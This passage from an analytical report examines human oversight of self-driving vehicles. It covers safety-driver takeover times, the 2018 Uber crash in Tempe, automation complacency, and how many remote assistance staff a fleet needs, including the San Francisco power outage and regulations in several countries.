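Heavy traffic can delay a takeover more than a phone conversation does. In one experiment that Liang and colleagues summarise, young drivers with no other task took over in 2.6 seconds in light traffic and 3.5 seconds in heavy traffic. Talking on the phone added less than 0.4 seconds at any traffic level. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, asked 26 drivers either to monitor the car or to read a newspaper, and then to take control without time pressure. The drivers were slower, and their times varied more, when they had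 been reading. Wang and Zhou note that takeovers in that study ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds.

Drivers also take longer to respond when they have more warning. An earlier review, summarised by Zhang and colleagues, found that drivers took 1.14 seconds on average when they had three seconds to take over, and 3.04 seconds when they had seven. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* cites an experiment in which drivers reacted fastest with three seconds' warning but most safely with seven, so a faster response isn't necessarily better.

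Drivers who are already watching the road respond much faster. Liang and colleagues calculated an average response time of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers in four manufacturers' real cars. The average was probably this short because most of the people in the cars were test drivers who were watching the road. The manufacturers' individual averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, so a company can't assume that its drivers will be as fast as the best.

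A watchful driver often doesn't need the alarm. In Wang and Zhou's recordings of ordinary driver assistance, drivers began to brake or steer before the system disengaged in 65.6% of the takeovers that involved either action. The alarm may also come too late. In road tests of two cars, *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* found that requests to take over came about half a second before the car left its lane.

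The danger often keeps growing after the safety driver takes over. In 78.5% of Wang and Zhou's 2,031 takeovers in which the car was still gaining on the vehicle ahead, the minimum time to collision was lower in the five seconds after the takeover than in the five seconds before. Automatic emergency braking should therefore stay on after a takeover.

### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car with a safety driver at the wheel killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a wide road in Tempe, Arizona. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives the sequence of events.

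| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The safety driver looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the woman about 350 feet away, and the software classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches repeatedly between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The software classifies her as a bicycle but does not expect her to enter the car's path |
| 1.5 | The software classifies her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around her |
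| 1.2 | The software recognises an emergency and holds back braking for one second |
| About 1 | The safety driver looks up |
| 0.2 | An alarm sounds and the software plans to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The safety driver starts to steer |
| 0 | The car hits the woman at 39 mph |

The woman was crossing outside a crosswalk, so this was a road-user-triggered failure, but her crossing was neither sudden nor hidden. The software discarded her previous positions each time it reclassified her, and Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing outside crosswalks. It therefore kept failing to predict her path, although it had detected her more than five seconds before the crash, and safety drivers are there to catch this kind of failure.

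The NTSB concluded that an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its severity. The woman would have been in such a driver's normal field of view once the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before impact. The board estimated that a driver who braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point could have stopped in time, a slightly stricter limit than the 2.4 seconds in the earlier table. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car slowly along the road and could see a colleague standing in for the woman from 637 feet away.

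The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down towards the phone for 34% of the 31.5 minutes that the car was moving on public roads. In the last three minutes she looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Her longest glance lasted 26.5 seconds, enough time for a car at 45 mph to travel about a third of a mile. That glance came on the same stretch of road during the previous lap.

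When the safety driver looked up, it was too late to do much. Even with full braking after a 0.7-second delay, the car would have hit the woman at about 37 mph. The software had slightly more time but was delaying braking for one second. Uber had added this delay because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. The company relied on the safety driver to respond during that second, but the car did not alert her when the delay began.

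Uber later removed the delay and let the software brake more abruptly. If the software had braked under the new settings as soon as it recognised the emergency, the car would have hit the woman at roughly 23 mph. Uber had also switched off the car's factory-fitted emergency braking during automated driving, to keep the two systems from interfering with each other. Volvo, which built the car, simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with the factory system on. The car missed her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

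Until a few months before the crash, Uber put two people in each test car. The driver watched the road while a passenger took notes on a laptop about how the software behaved. In September and October 2017, Uber gave both jobs to the driver. It argued that a new tablet had made note-taking simple enough for one person, and the change let it run more test cars. Other companies, such as Cruise, still used two people, according to Fortune (2019).

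The NTSB gave the driver's distraction as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of its drivers and lack of measures to keep them attentive, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. Uber had a camera pointing at the driver, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings, usually only after someone reported a possible violation. They still caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule between April 2017 and February 2018, and the company dismissed nine of them. This driver had received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed her recordings.

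A supervisor could easily have checked whether the driver was watching the road. If the supervisor had viewed ten random moments of video from her last trip, all taken while the car was moving, there would have been a 98% chance that at least one showed her looking down. One glance proves little, but it would have been a good reason to watch the rest of the video.

### Why attention fades

Psychologists have known since the 1940s that people watching for rare signals begin to miss more of them, often within the first half-hour. Safety drivers face the same problem because the car usually drives without needing help. The NTSB uses the term "automation complacency" for when people monitor an automated system less carefully than they should, typically because it seldom fails. It cites evidence from simulated industrial monitoring, air traffic control, aviation crashes and the grounding of a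 passenger ship.

That research also found that people are worse at detecting failures when failures are rarer, so an operator that improves its software may gain less safety than it expects. Suppose a car fails ten times in 1,000 hours and the safety driver catches 90% of the failures, leaving one uncaught. Better software cuts the failures to one, but the driver, who now rarely sees a failure, catches only 50%. Failures have fallen by 90%, but uncaught failures have fallen by only half, from one to an average of 0.5. These percentages are invented, and each operator would have to measure its own.

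The driver in Tempe knew the route well and had completed it 73 times with the car driving itself. A limit on shift length would not have prevented the crash, because she had been on duty at the wheel for about 45 minutes and the NTSB found no evidence of fatigue. She had also started looking down before the car left Uber's premises.

False alarms also weaken the response, because people learn that an alarm usually means nothing. Liang and colleagues cite a warning that drivers may mistake a genuine request for a false alarm and ignore it if it comes too early. This is a problem for long-range predictions, because a safety driver alerted seven seconds before a predicted failure may look up and see an ordinary street.

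An operator should judge a failure predictor by the share of failures that safety drivers respond to. If a predictor flags 86% of failures but sounds so often that drivers act on only half of its alarms, they respond to 43% of failures. If another predictor flags only 60% of failures but drivers trust it enough to act on 90% of its alarms, they respond to 54%. The operator can measure response rates from recordings of what its drivers do after each alarm.

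### Choosing routes and hours

Safety drivers are most useful where failures are fairly common and develop slowly enough for a person to catch, which isn't always on the most dangerous streets. Suppose a street beside a school has ten failures per million miles, but eight involve children who appear too late for anyone to react. A wide main road has four, and a watchful driver could catch three. A safety driver would then prevent more crashes on the main road. The school street needs a lower speed first, which would also give any safety driver there more time to react.

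An operator can replay its hard-braking events and near-misses to estimate what share of failures a safety driver could catch. For each event, the operator marks when the road user first did something unexpected and when the car had to start braking. If those times are at least 1.5 seconds apart, an attentive driver could probably have responded.

A robotaxi can't pick up a safety driver for a single street, so the operator has to assign drivers by district, shift or software version. The case for a driver is strongest in a new city, at hours when the fleet has driven little, and in the first weeks after a major update, because that is when the operator knows least about how the car fails. Failures are probably also more frequent then, which should help the driver stay alert.

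### One person or two

A second person can spot a hazard that the driver misses. If two people each looked away 34% of the time, independently, both would be looking away 12% of the time. In practice, this figure may be higher because they may talk to each other or each assume that the other is watching. However, having a colleague in the next seat makes it much harder for the driver to watch television, and the NTSB describes the second person as a reminder of the driver's responsibilities.

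When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car again. The person in the driver's seat now only watched the road and took over when needed, while the other took notes and helped watch the road. This division of tasks matters more than the number of people. A lone safety driver doesn't need a note-taker if the car records events automatically, or if the driver can report them by voice or after parking.

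Putting a second person in each car adds wages and also slows testing. With 100 trained staff, an operator can run 100 cars with one person each or 50 cars with two, and the smaller fleet takes twice as long to collect the same test mileage. It makes sense to start with two people and move to one only after in-car recordings show that drivers remain attentive. Uber moved to one person per car while it was barely checking on its drivers.

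### Shifts, cameras and staged events

Uber originally let its drivers spend up to ten hours a day at the wheel, with a compulsory break after four and a half. After the crash it set a limit of four hours per shift in the driver's seat, with a break after two. It based its new fatigue policy on a programme for commercial drivers, who are busy steering and braking. People who only watch may need shorter spells. If the car carries two qualified people, they can swap seats every half-hour or hour. The operator can then check whether drivers look away from the road more, or respond less well to hazards, as the time since the last swap increases, and adjust the interval accordingly.

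Driver-monitoring cameras can detect distraction within seconds. Uber's new system sounds a chime when the driver has looked away for several seconds and sends a report to a supervisor, who reviews the video. Such a system would probably have exposed the Tempe driver's habit of looking away on her first lap. The chime can also become a nuisance alarm, for example if it sounds whenever a driver checks a mirror, so the operator should track how often supervisors confirm that the driver was distracted.

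A camera can't tell whether someone looking at the road is paying attention. In *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) cite evidence that eyes on the road and hands on the wheel only weakly predict a safe takeover. They built a simulated driver that misjudges distances, reacts strongly to fast-approaching objects and acts after a delay. They continuously adjusted it to match a real driver's behavior. In tests with 41 people, it anticipated dangerous takeovers earlier than versions without this adjustment. A car could use such a model to correct a safety driver's bad first response, though the operator would need to check that it doesn't override good ones.

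An operator can test drivers' attention directly by sending a dummy across the road on a closed course without warning and timing the response. If drivers respond in time in all 30 staged events, the operator can be 95% confident that they would miss fewer than about 10% of similar events. The practice itself may also help, since Zhang and colleagues found that people respond faster after an earlier takeover.

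Training alone isn't enough. Uber's three-week course included motorised dummies and practice with pedestrians crossing outside crosswalks. The Tempe driver joined in June 2017, about nine months before the crash, and completed the course then or soon afterwards. Staged events should therefore continue throughout a driver's employment. Drivers on a closed course also expect something to happen, so they probably perform better there than during ordinary driving, and the operator still needs the camera recordings.

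### Briefings, alarms and displays

A safety driver should know what the car does badly. In Tempe, the software didn't expect people to cross away from crosswalks, and it would delay emergency braking by a second. A driver who knows this has a reason to cover the brake whenever someone is standing on the central reservation.

Before each route, the operator can add a short base-rate briefing, such as "children cross between parked cars on this street from three o'clock". It takes a minute and, unlike an alert during the drive, can't distract the driver or come at the wrong moment. A driver will probably remember few streets from a list of 20, so the briefing should cover only the places where the information would change what the driver does.

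An event alarm that sounds one second before a pedestrian crosses is too late for a distracted driver and often redundant for an attentive one. An alarm several seconds earlier leaves enough time but is usually false, as the base-rate arithmetic showed. Liang and colleagues propose setting the warning time for each situation by predicting how long the driver will take to respond and adding a margin. That could work for a lane closure that the car detects well in advance. The car can't reliably predict a pedestrian's decision to cross that early, so it should slow down by itself before sounding any alarm.

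Displays that show what the car detects or plans are an alternative to alarms. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, tested them with 48 drivers in a simulator. Each driver faced six failures that came without any warning, including pedestrians who stepped out from behind a parked vehicle or an advertising board. A head-up display, which projects images onto the driver's view of the road, showed one of four things:

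- nothing
- boxes around the objects the car had detected
- the car's planned path
- both the boxes and the path

When the car failed, the display omitted the box around the hazard, showed a planned path that ran into the hazard, or both. A driver who noticed the mismatch could take over before the car did anything wrong. The boxes improved drivers' awareness of the situation the most, while the planned path increased their trust the most. The analysis suggested that the displays improved takeovers mainly by improving awareness.

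The boxes look more promising for a safety driver. Greater trust, though welcome in a passenger, could make a safety driver less watchful. With the boxes, however, the driver still has to notice when one is missing, and a missing box can't reveal a pedestrian who is still hidden. The experiment had only 12 drivers per display, and each met six failures in one session, so it doesn't show whether people would still check the boxes after weeks without a failure.

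The study didn't compare the displays with a briefing. An operator could compare them by giving some drivers a briefing, some the displays and some both, then measuring how they respond to the same staged events after several uneventful weeks.

### Monitors in the passenger seat

When Tesla launched its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, it put safety monitors in the front passenger seat. A person there can watch the road as well as a driver can, but has no brake pedal unless the operator fits one, as driving schools do. The controls within reach therefore limit what the monitor can prevent.

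If the monitor has a button that stops the car at a gentle 3 m/s², a car travelling at 25 mph will stop 21 metres after the brakes engage, compared with 8 metres in an emergency stop. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds, the monitor has to notice the hazard 2.6 seconds before impact, while a driver with a brake pedal has to notice it only 1.4 seconds before. Such a monitor can help when a car is stuck or heading slowly into a closed lane, but will rarely save a pedestrian.

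An operator shouldn't count miles with a passenger-seat monitor as safety-driver miles or as driverless miles. Anyone comparing companies should ask where the supervisor sat, what controls they had and how often they used them. If the monitor's only job is to answer passengers' questions and help a stuck car, remote staff may be able to do it.

### When to remove the safety driver

Before removing safety drivers, an operator needs evidence about how the car would perform without them. Crash counts alone can't provide it, because they leave out the crashes that the drivers prevented. If safety drivers prevent nine in ten crashes, the car will crash ten times as often once they leave. The operator therefore has to add the prevented crashes to the count, and it can estimate their number by replaying takeovers in simulation.

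As with the school bus stops, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after *n* miles without such a failure is about 3/*n*. Zhao and colleagues explain that if the true rate were above this bound, the chance of seeing no failures in *n* miles would be at most 5%. This doesn't mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound.

To show that its cars have fewer than one serious failure per million miles, an operator needs three million miles without a serious failure. With 50 cars each driving 100 miles a day, that takes 600 days. If one failure occurs, the bound rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the operator needs about 4.7 million miles in total.

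A car that is safe enough can easily fail this test. A car whose true rate is one failure per two million miles, half the permitted rate, has only a 22% chance of driving three million miles without a failure. At one per ten million miles, the chance is 74%. An operator should therefore plan for some failures and decide beforehand how many extra miles each will require. If it restarts the count after every failure until it gets a clean run, the 95% confidence level no longer holds.

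Evidence from before the road test can reduce the mileage. Zhao and colleagues' method asks how confident the assessor was, before testing, that the failure rate was no higher than some ambitious target ε. It then assumes the least favourable beliefs consistent with that answer. With no failures in *n* miles, the probability that the rate is below the required limit *p* is at least

θe^(−ε*n*) / (θe^(−ε*n*) + (1 − θ)e^(−*pn*)),

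where θ is the assessor's initial confidence. The table uses a limit of one failure per million miles and a target of one per ten million.

| Initial confidence that the car meets the target | Failure-free miles needed for 95% probability |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1.7 million |
| 50% | 3.3 million |
| 10% | 5.7 million |

Starting with high confidence reduces the required driving by over a million miles, but the operator has to justify that confidence, for example with evidence about a separate safety system that can stop the car if the main software fails. An outside assessor should choose the starting confidence level, because the operator has an interest in setting it at 80%.

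A software update weakens all this evidence because the previous version drove those miles. A backup system that handled the old version's failures may not handle the new version's. The strictest approach resets *n* to zero after each update. The 50-car fleet drives 300,000 miles in 60 days, so with a major update every 60 days, it can never show a rate below one failure per 100,000 miles. It would need 500 cars to reach three million miles between updates.

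Starting from zero is too strict for an update that changes only the passenger screen, but probably about right for a retrained driving network. For cases in between, Zhao and colleagues extend their method to use any relationship between the old and new failure rates that the assessor can justify. The same applies when the cars move to a new city, because new streets can change the failure rate as much as new software can.

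An operator can gather some of the missing evidence by running the new software version on recordings of old failures and near-misses, though the road users in those recordings won't react to what it does. The operator can then put safety drivers back in part of the fleet while the new version builds up miles, starting on the routes where a watchful person could catch the most failures.

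## Deploying remote monitors

Once the safety driver leaves the car, people have to help it over a data link. Remote staff do one of three jobs. A fleet monitor watches many vehicles at once, on a map and through their cameras. A remote assistant responds when a vehicle sends a request for help. A remote driver steers and brakes a single vehicle.

### Why remote staff can't stop a sudden collision

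In all three jobs, the video takes time to arrive, the person has to notice the problem and understand the scene, and the reply has to travel back. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports a median network delay of 150 milliseconds each way for the company's American centres and 250 for those abroad. The table uses the American figure and the human response times from earlier sections.

| Job | Network, both ways | Human response | Total | Distance covered at 25 mph |
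|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote driver who expects the hazard | 0.3 s | 0.7 s | 1.0 s | 11 m |
| Remote driver taken by surprise | 0.3 s | 1.5 s | 1.8 s | 20 m |
| Monitor alerted by an alarm | 0.3 s | 2.7 s | 3.0 s | 34 m |
| Assistant answering a request | 0.3 s | 4.7 s | 5.0 s | 56 m |

The last row is an assumption, because Waymo says only that an answer takes "a matter of seconds" on average. The 2.7 seconds given for the monitor is the average takeover time for drivers sitting in the car. A monitor would probably take longer because they must first find the right vehicle's cameras.

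If someone steps out one second ahead of a car going 25 mph, the best-prepared remote driver can brake only as the car reaches that person. The boy who ran out from beside the van was closer than that, so a remote driver's braking command would have arrived after the impact. A faster network would hardly have helped, because even an alert safety driver in the car would have hit him.

A monitor also has to be looking at the right vehicle. If one person checks ten video feeds in turn for two seconds each, a hazard that develops over four seconds would appear on the screen only about 30% of the time, often too late to act on. People watching for rare events also lose concentration, as safety drivers do.

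Remote driving makes more sense at very low speeds. At 10 mph, a remote driver who expects the hazard can stop within about 6 metres, compared with 19 metres at 25 mph. Tesla lets its staff take direct control only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less, and then limits the car to 10 mph. It describes direct control as a last resort for moving a car out of a bad position.

### What remote staff can do

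Remote staff are useful for problems that last longer than the staff take to respond. The most common is probably a car that has stopped because its software can't determine how to continue. An assistant can confirm that a lane is closed or suggest a path round a parked lorry, and the car then carries out the manoeuvre itself. Motional, a robotaxi developer, says unusual stationary obstacles fell from about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 to about 6% now because its software has become better at changing lanes and avoiding obstacles.

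The car can check some of the advice it gets. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a path, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter that path. A car can't easily check advice about something its own software was uncertain about. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, cites an NTSB investigation in which a Waymo car passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after a remote assistant gave the car incorrect information. When wrongly clearing the car to proceed could put a child at risk, an operator could require two assistants to agree before the car moves.

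Remote staff can also keep cars away from hazards. If a fire closes a street, they can reroute every vehicle heading there. California gives companies two minutes to pass an emergency geofencing message on to their fleets. A car travelling at 25 mph covers about 0.8 miles in that time, so the closed area needs a wide margin.

After a crash, remote staff can call an ambulance, as Waymo's did in Santa Monica. They can also talk to passengers and the police, arrange a tow, and keep the car still. Waymo says its cars pull over after detecting a collision, even if no person has confirmed it. Cruise's robotaxi dragged a pedestrian during a manoeuvre of this kind. An operator should therefore make sure that, before moving, the car either confirms that nobody is underneath it or waits for someone to check the cameras.

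### How companies staff this work

Most of the public information comes from letters that Aurora (2026), a self-driving truck company, and six other companies sent to Senator Edward Markey, who had asked them about their remote staff. His office obtained some of the network delay figures by asking follow-up questions.

| Company | Where remote staff sit | Network delay, one way | Remote driving |
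|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Arizona, Michigan, Philippines | 150 ms (US), 250 ms (abroad) | No, but has a 2 mph tool for clearing a fast lane |
| Tesla | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given | Up to 10 mph, as a last resort |
| Zoox | Several US centres | 333 ms at worst | No |
| May Mobility | Ann Arbor | 100–140 ms, 500 ms at worst | No |
| Motional | Las Vegas | 300 ms from the car, 80 ms to it | No |
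| Nuro | United States | 200 ms | No |
| Aurora | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given | No |

Markey's office argues that the longer delays are a safety risk, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That research is a good reason to limit remote driving, but it is weak evidence about assistance, where the car keeps driving and the person takes several seconds to answer anyway. The office acknowledges that nobody has established what delay would make assistance dangerous.

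An operator can quote two very different ratios of vehicles to agents for the same team, depending on whether it counts the whole fleet or only the vehicles on the road. In February 2026, Waymo had about 3,000 vehicles and about 70 agents on duty at any time, roughly half of them in the Philippines. That is 43 vehicles per agent, but many of those vehicles are parked or charging at any given moment. The fleet was driving over four million miles a week, which at an average of 15 mph means about 1,600 vehicles on the road at a time, or 23 per agent.

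Both ratios are now out of date. Waymo's fleet had grown by about half by November, and no newer count of agents appears to be public. The company was serving 13 metropolitan areas by September but kept its fleet sizes there private, according to Herger (2026), in *4 Million Trips Per Month?*

All seven companies refused to tell Markey how often their vehicles request help. Waymo says that requests per mile have fallen, and that its cars resolve the vast majority of them before an agent answers. If each answer takes 30 seconds, 70 agents working without a pause could answer 8,400 requests an hour. Waymo's cars together drive about 24,000 miles in an average hour, so agents answer at most about one request every three miles, and possibly far fewer.

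The companies also don't publish how waiting times vary. Some waits could be very long even if the average is "a matter of seconds". If 99% of requests take five seconds and 1% take ten minutes, the average is about 11 seconds. Waymo declined to describe any crashes or near-misses in which remote assistance played a part, while Motional said it had had none.

### How many agents a fleet needs

Suppose 3,000 vehicles are driving, each sends a help request once every two hours, and an agent takes 30 seconds to handle a request. The fleet sends 1,500 requests an hour, which is 12.5 hours of work, so on average 12.5 agents are busy. Thirteen agents would be enough if the requests arrived at even intervals, but they arrive at random, so queues form when several come in at once.

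The Erlang C formula, which call centres use, gives the chance that a request has to wait. With *N* agents and an average of *a* busy, let

*A* = (*a*^*N*/*N*!) × *N*/(*N* − *a*).

The chance of waiting is then

*C* = *A*/(*A* + Σ *a*^*k*/*k*!),

where the sum runs from *k* = 0 to *N* − 1. If dealing with a request takes *s* seconds on average, the chance of waiting longer than *t* seconds is *C*e^(−(*N* − *a*)*t*/*s*).

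| Agents | Vehicles per agent | Requests that wait over 10 seconds | Average wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 231 | 72% | 51 s |
| 14 | 214 | 36% | 12 s |
| 15 | 200 | 17% | 5 s |
| 16 | 188 | 8% | 2 s |
| 17 | 176 | 4% | 1 s |

Most waits are under ten seconds with 14 agents, and 96% are with 17. Going from 13 agents to 17 cuts the average wait from almost a minute to one second, so having slightly too few agents can leave cars stopped for much longer.

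Seventeen agents can answer at most 2,040 requests an hour, only 36% more than the normal load. If a citywide event makes every vehicle send requests ten times as often, and each one waits in place for an answer, 250 requests arrive each minute at first and the agents clear 34. Nearly 1,500 vehicles are stopped after ten minutes, and about 2,400 after half an hour. The queue stops growing at around 2,600 because so few vehicles are still moving and able to send requests. By then, the average wait is an hour and a quarter.

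The operator would need 132 agents to keep 95% of waits under ten seconds during such an event. Even if only a tenth of the vehicles sent requests ten times as often, the fleet would make 2,850 requests an hour, well above what 17 agents can handle. Vehicles in cities with no emergency would then wait too, unless the operator gave them a separate queue.

Erlang C assumes that requests are independent, which is reasonable on an ordinary day. In an emergency, one stopped car can block the next, which then sends a request too.

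### The San Francisco power outage

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and many of its traffic signals. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an agent to confirm that it is safe to proceed. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the outage caused a "concentrated spike" in these requests and a backlog. Waymo told the state's utilities commission that cars which ask at a dark signal wait until an agent answers. The queue in the example collapses because it makes the same assumption.

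Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Emergency dispatchers called Waymo 31 times to get vehicles moved, and were on hold for 53 minutes during one call. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that staff or first responders had to retrieve vehicles manually at least 63 times. Waymo's cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, including the substation fire.

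SFCTA also writes that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but this is probably a count of stops, because Waymo says that only 829 of its vehicles drove in the affected area between noon and 11 pm. *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (Wang, 2026) describes nearly 1,600 stoppages. That is about two long stops per vehicle, though ordinary congestion may have caused some of them.

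Waymo's cars crossed more than 7,000 intersections with dark signals that day. If every crossing had needed a 30-second answer, only about five agents would have been busy on average over those 11 hours, so the total number of crossings can't explain the backlog. Requests may have arrived in a much shorter burst, answers may have taken far longer than usual, or too few agents may have had the right training. Cars may also have sent repeated requests. Waymo hasn't published the figures that would show which of these happened. In January 2026 it declined to give officials a timeline or the number of stalled vehicles, citing trade secrets, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026).

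More agents would have solved only part of the problem. The outage also knocked out mobile phone networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and an agent can't help a car that has lost its connection. Some robotaxis were also blocking others. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free such cars in a particular order, which is difficult if each request goes to a different agent who sees only one car.

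A fleet monitor watching the map could have seen cars stopping at one dark signal after another and told the rest to park before they reached the area. Waymo eventually told its fleet to pull over and brought the cars back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed, and called the incident an "operational management failure".

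Waymo has since updated its software to give cars more information about regional outages and introduced a system to handle the most urgent problems first. The software change is probably more important, because a car with information about a district-wide outage has less reason to request help at each signal.

The 53-minute hold should be easier to prevent. The 31 calls in 11 hours averaged about one every 20 minutes. If they came at random and each took ten minutes, three people with no other duties could have answered 99% of them immediately. The calls were probably bunched, so an operator would want a few more people. It also shouldn't put calls from the fire service in the same queue as requests from the cars.

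### Using base rates to plan staffing

Remote staff can use a forecast of the next hour, though a warning about the next second comes too late for them. Waymo tracks requests by city and time of day to plan its staffing. An operator can add school hours, concerts, roadworks and storms to the forecast. In the example, if a storm doubled the request rate, the team would need 30 agents instead of 17. With only 17, the team would be overwhelmed almost as surely as in the citywide event.

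If the operator can't find 13 more agents, it can bring the load back to normal by halving the number of cars on the road to 1,500. Zoox says it makes fewer robotaxis available when its remote staff are too busy. This is sensible, but the operator has to act early, because a car already waiting at a junction can't drive itself back to the depot.

An operator can also use base rates to decide which requests come first. A car stopped on rail tracks or outside a fire station should go ahead of one waiting in a car park. The operator might send requests from cars near a school at three o'clock to agents who know the local school bus rules. It could also have the monitor check that cars are keeping to their lower speed limits there.

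Event alarms would overwhelm the same team. Even with a strict limit of one false alarm per vehicle per hour, 3,000 vehicles would produce 3,000 false alarms an hour, twice the number of genuine requests for help. Kuhn reported about 54 false positives per vehicle per hour for BMW's test cars. At that rate, the 3,000 vehicles would produce 162,000 an hour, and dismissing them at ten seconds each would occupy 450 agents full time.

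The agents would also rarely prevent failures. Kuhn's predictor gave about seven seconds' warning, so the failure would happen before the agent finished a ten-second look. The car should respond to event alarms by slowing down, and should contact a person only if it then gets stuck. An analyst can later count the alarms by street to find places where the cars often have trouble.

### Rules on remote staff

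California's rules of April 2026 require a company to tell the California DMV how it assigns requests and decides how many agents to have available, but they set no maximum number of vehicles per agent. The company may give a request only to someone trained and certified for that type of request, and every agent must be able to immobilise the vehicle. A DMV regulation on deployed vehicles extends these rules to commercial services.

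Agents need a driving licence, but the department accepts foreign ones, so Waymo can keep its staff in the Philippines. Markey's office objects that a foreign licence doesn't show knowledge of American road rules. Waymo replies that it trains these agents on local rules and reserves the most complex emergencies for staff in the United States. A test on the questions an agent will answer, such as when a car may pass a school bus, would probably be better evidence than a foreign or American licence.

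Since 1 July 2026, the state has required companies to answer emergency officials' calls within 30 seconds. Companies must also file monthly reports of vehicles that stopped in a traffic lane and needed a human driver to move them, including how long each was stuck and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle. But a car that waits ten minutes for an assistant and then drives on by itself wouldn't count, so the reports will miss many of the delays that matter for staffing.

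Germany has required a "technical supervisor" for driverless vehicles since 2021. This person can switch off the automated driving remotely and approve manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes, but doesn't have to watch the vehicle continuously. The law sets no fixed ratio of supervisors to vehicles. A separate trial ordinance, in force since December 2025, covers remote driving.

The United Kingdom's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 makes a licensed operator responsible for detecting and dealing with problems on journeys where nobody in the vehicle is in charge. It doesn't set a ratio of monitors to vehicles, and it leaves the detailed requirements to later regulations. The government planned to bring the full system into force in the second half of 2027.

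China comes closest to setting a fixed ratio of remote officers to vehicles. Guidelines its transport ministry issued in December 2023 let driverless taxis operate in designated areas with remote safety officers, if the city agrees, but call for at least one officer for every three vehicles. Cities also have their own rules. At one to three, the 3,000 vehicles in the example would need at least 1,000 officers, compared with 17 under the Erlang calculation and about 70 at Waymo.

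### Whether to fix a ratio

A regulator can easily check a fixed ratio by counting people and vehicles, without knowing how often the vehicles send requests for help. This is useful while companies keep that figure secret. A fixed ratio also stops a company from employing only enough agents for an ordinary day. A team of seventeen would look efficient until the first big power cut, when it would be too small to handle the requests.

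But the right number of agents also depends on how often vehicles request help and how large each team is, and a fixed ratio accounts for neither. If each vehicle in the example requested help every four hours instead of every two, the fleet would need far fewer agents. A company that had to keep the same number anyway would have less reason to improve its software. If the operator split its 3,000 vehicles among ten separate city teams, each team would need four agents to keep 95% of waits under ten seconds, or 40 in total instead of 17. A ratio that suits a large shared team would therefore be too lenient for a small company.

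A high ratio doesn't guarantee a quick answer in an emergency either, because the staff may lack the right training or the phone network may be down. Koopman said in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that, after the blackout, regulators should require proof that robotaxis would handle an earthquake properly. Senator Edward J. Markey's office says he is preparing federal legislation on remote staff and has asked NHTSA to investigate.

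A limit on waiting times would deal with most of these objections. A regulator could require, for example, that 95% of vehicles blocking a lane get an answer within ten seconds, and that the company publish its results every month. It could also test the company with a simulated tenfold rise in requests, combined with a loss of the phone network in part of the city. The company could pass by hiring agents, improving its software or showing that it can clear its cars off the streets quickly enough. Until companies publish their waiting times, a minimum ratio of agents to vehicles is a reasonable stopgap, provided it counts only vehicles on the road and agents trained to answer their requests.
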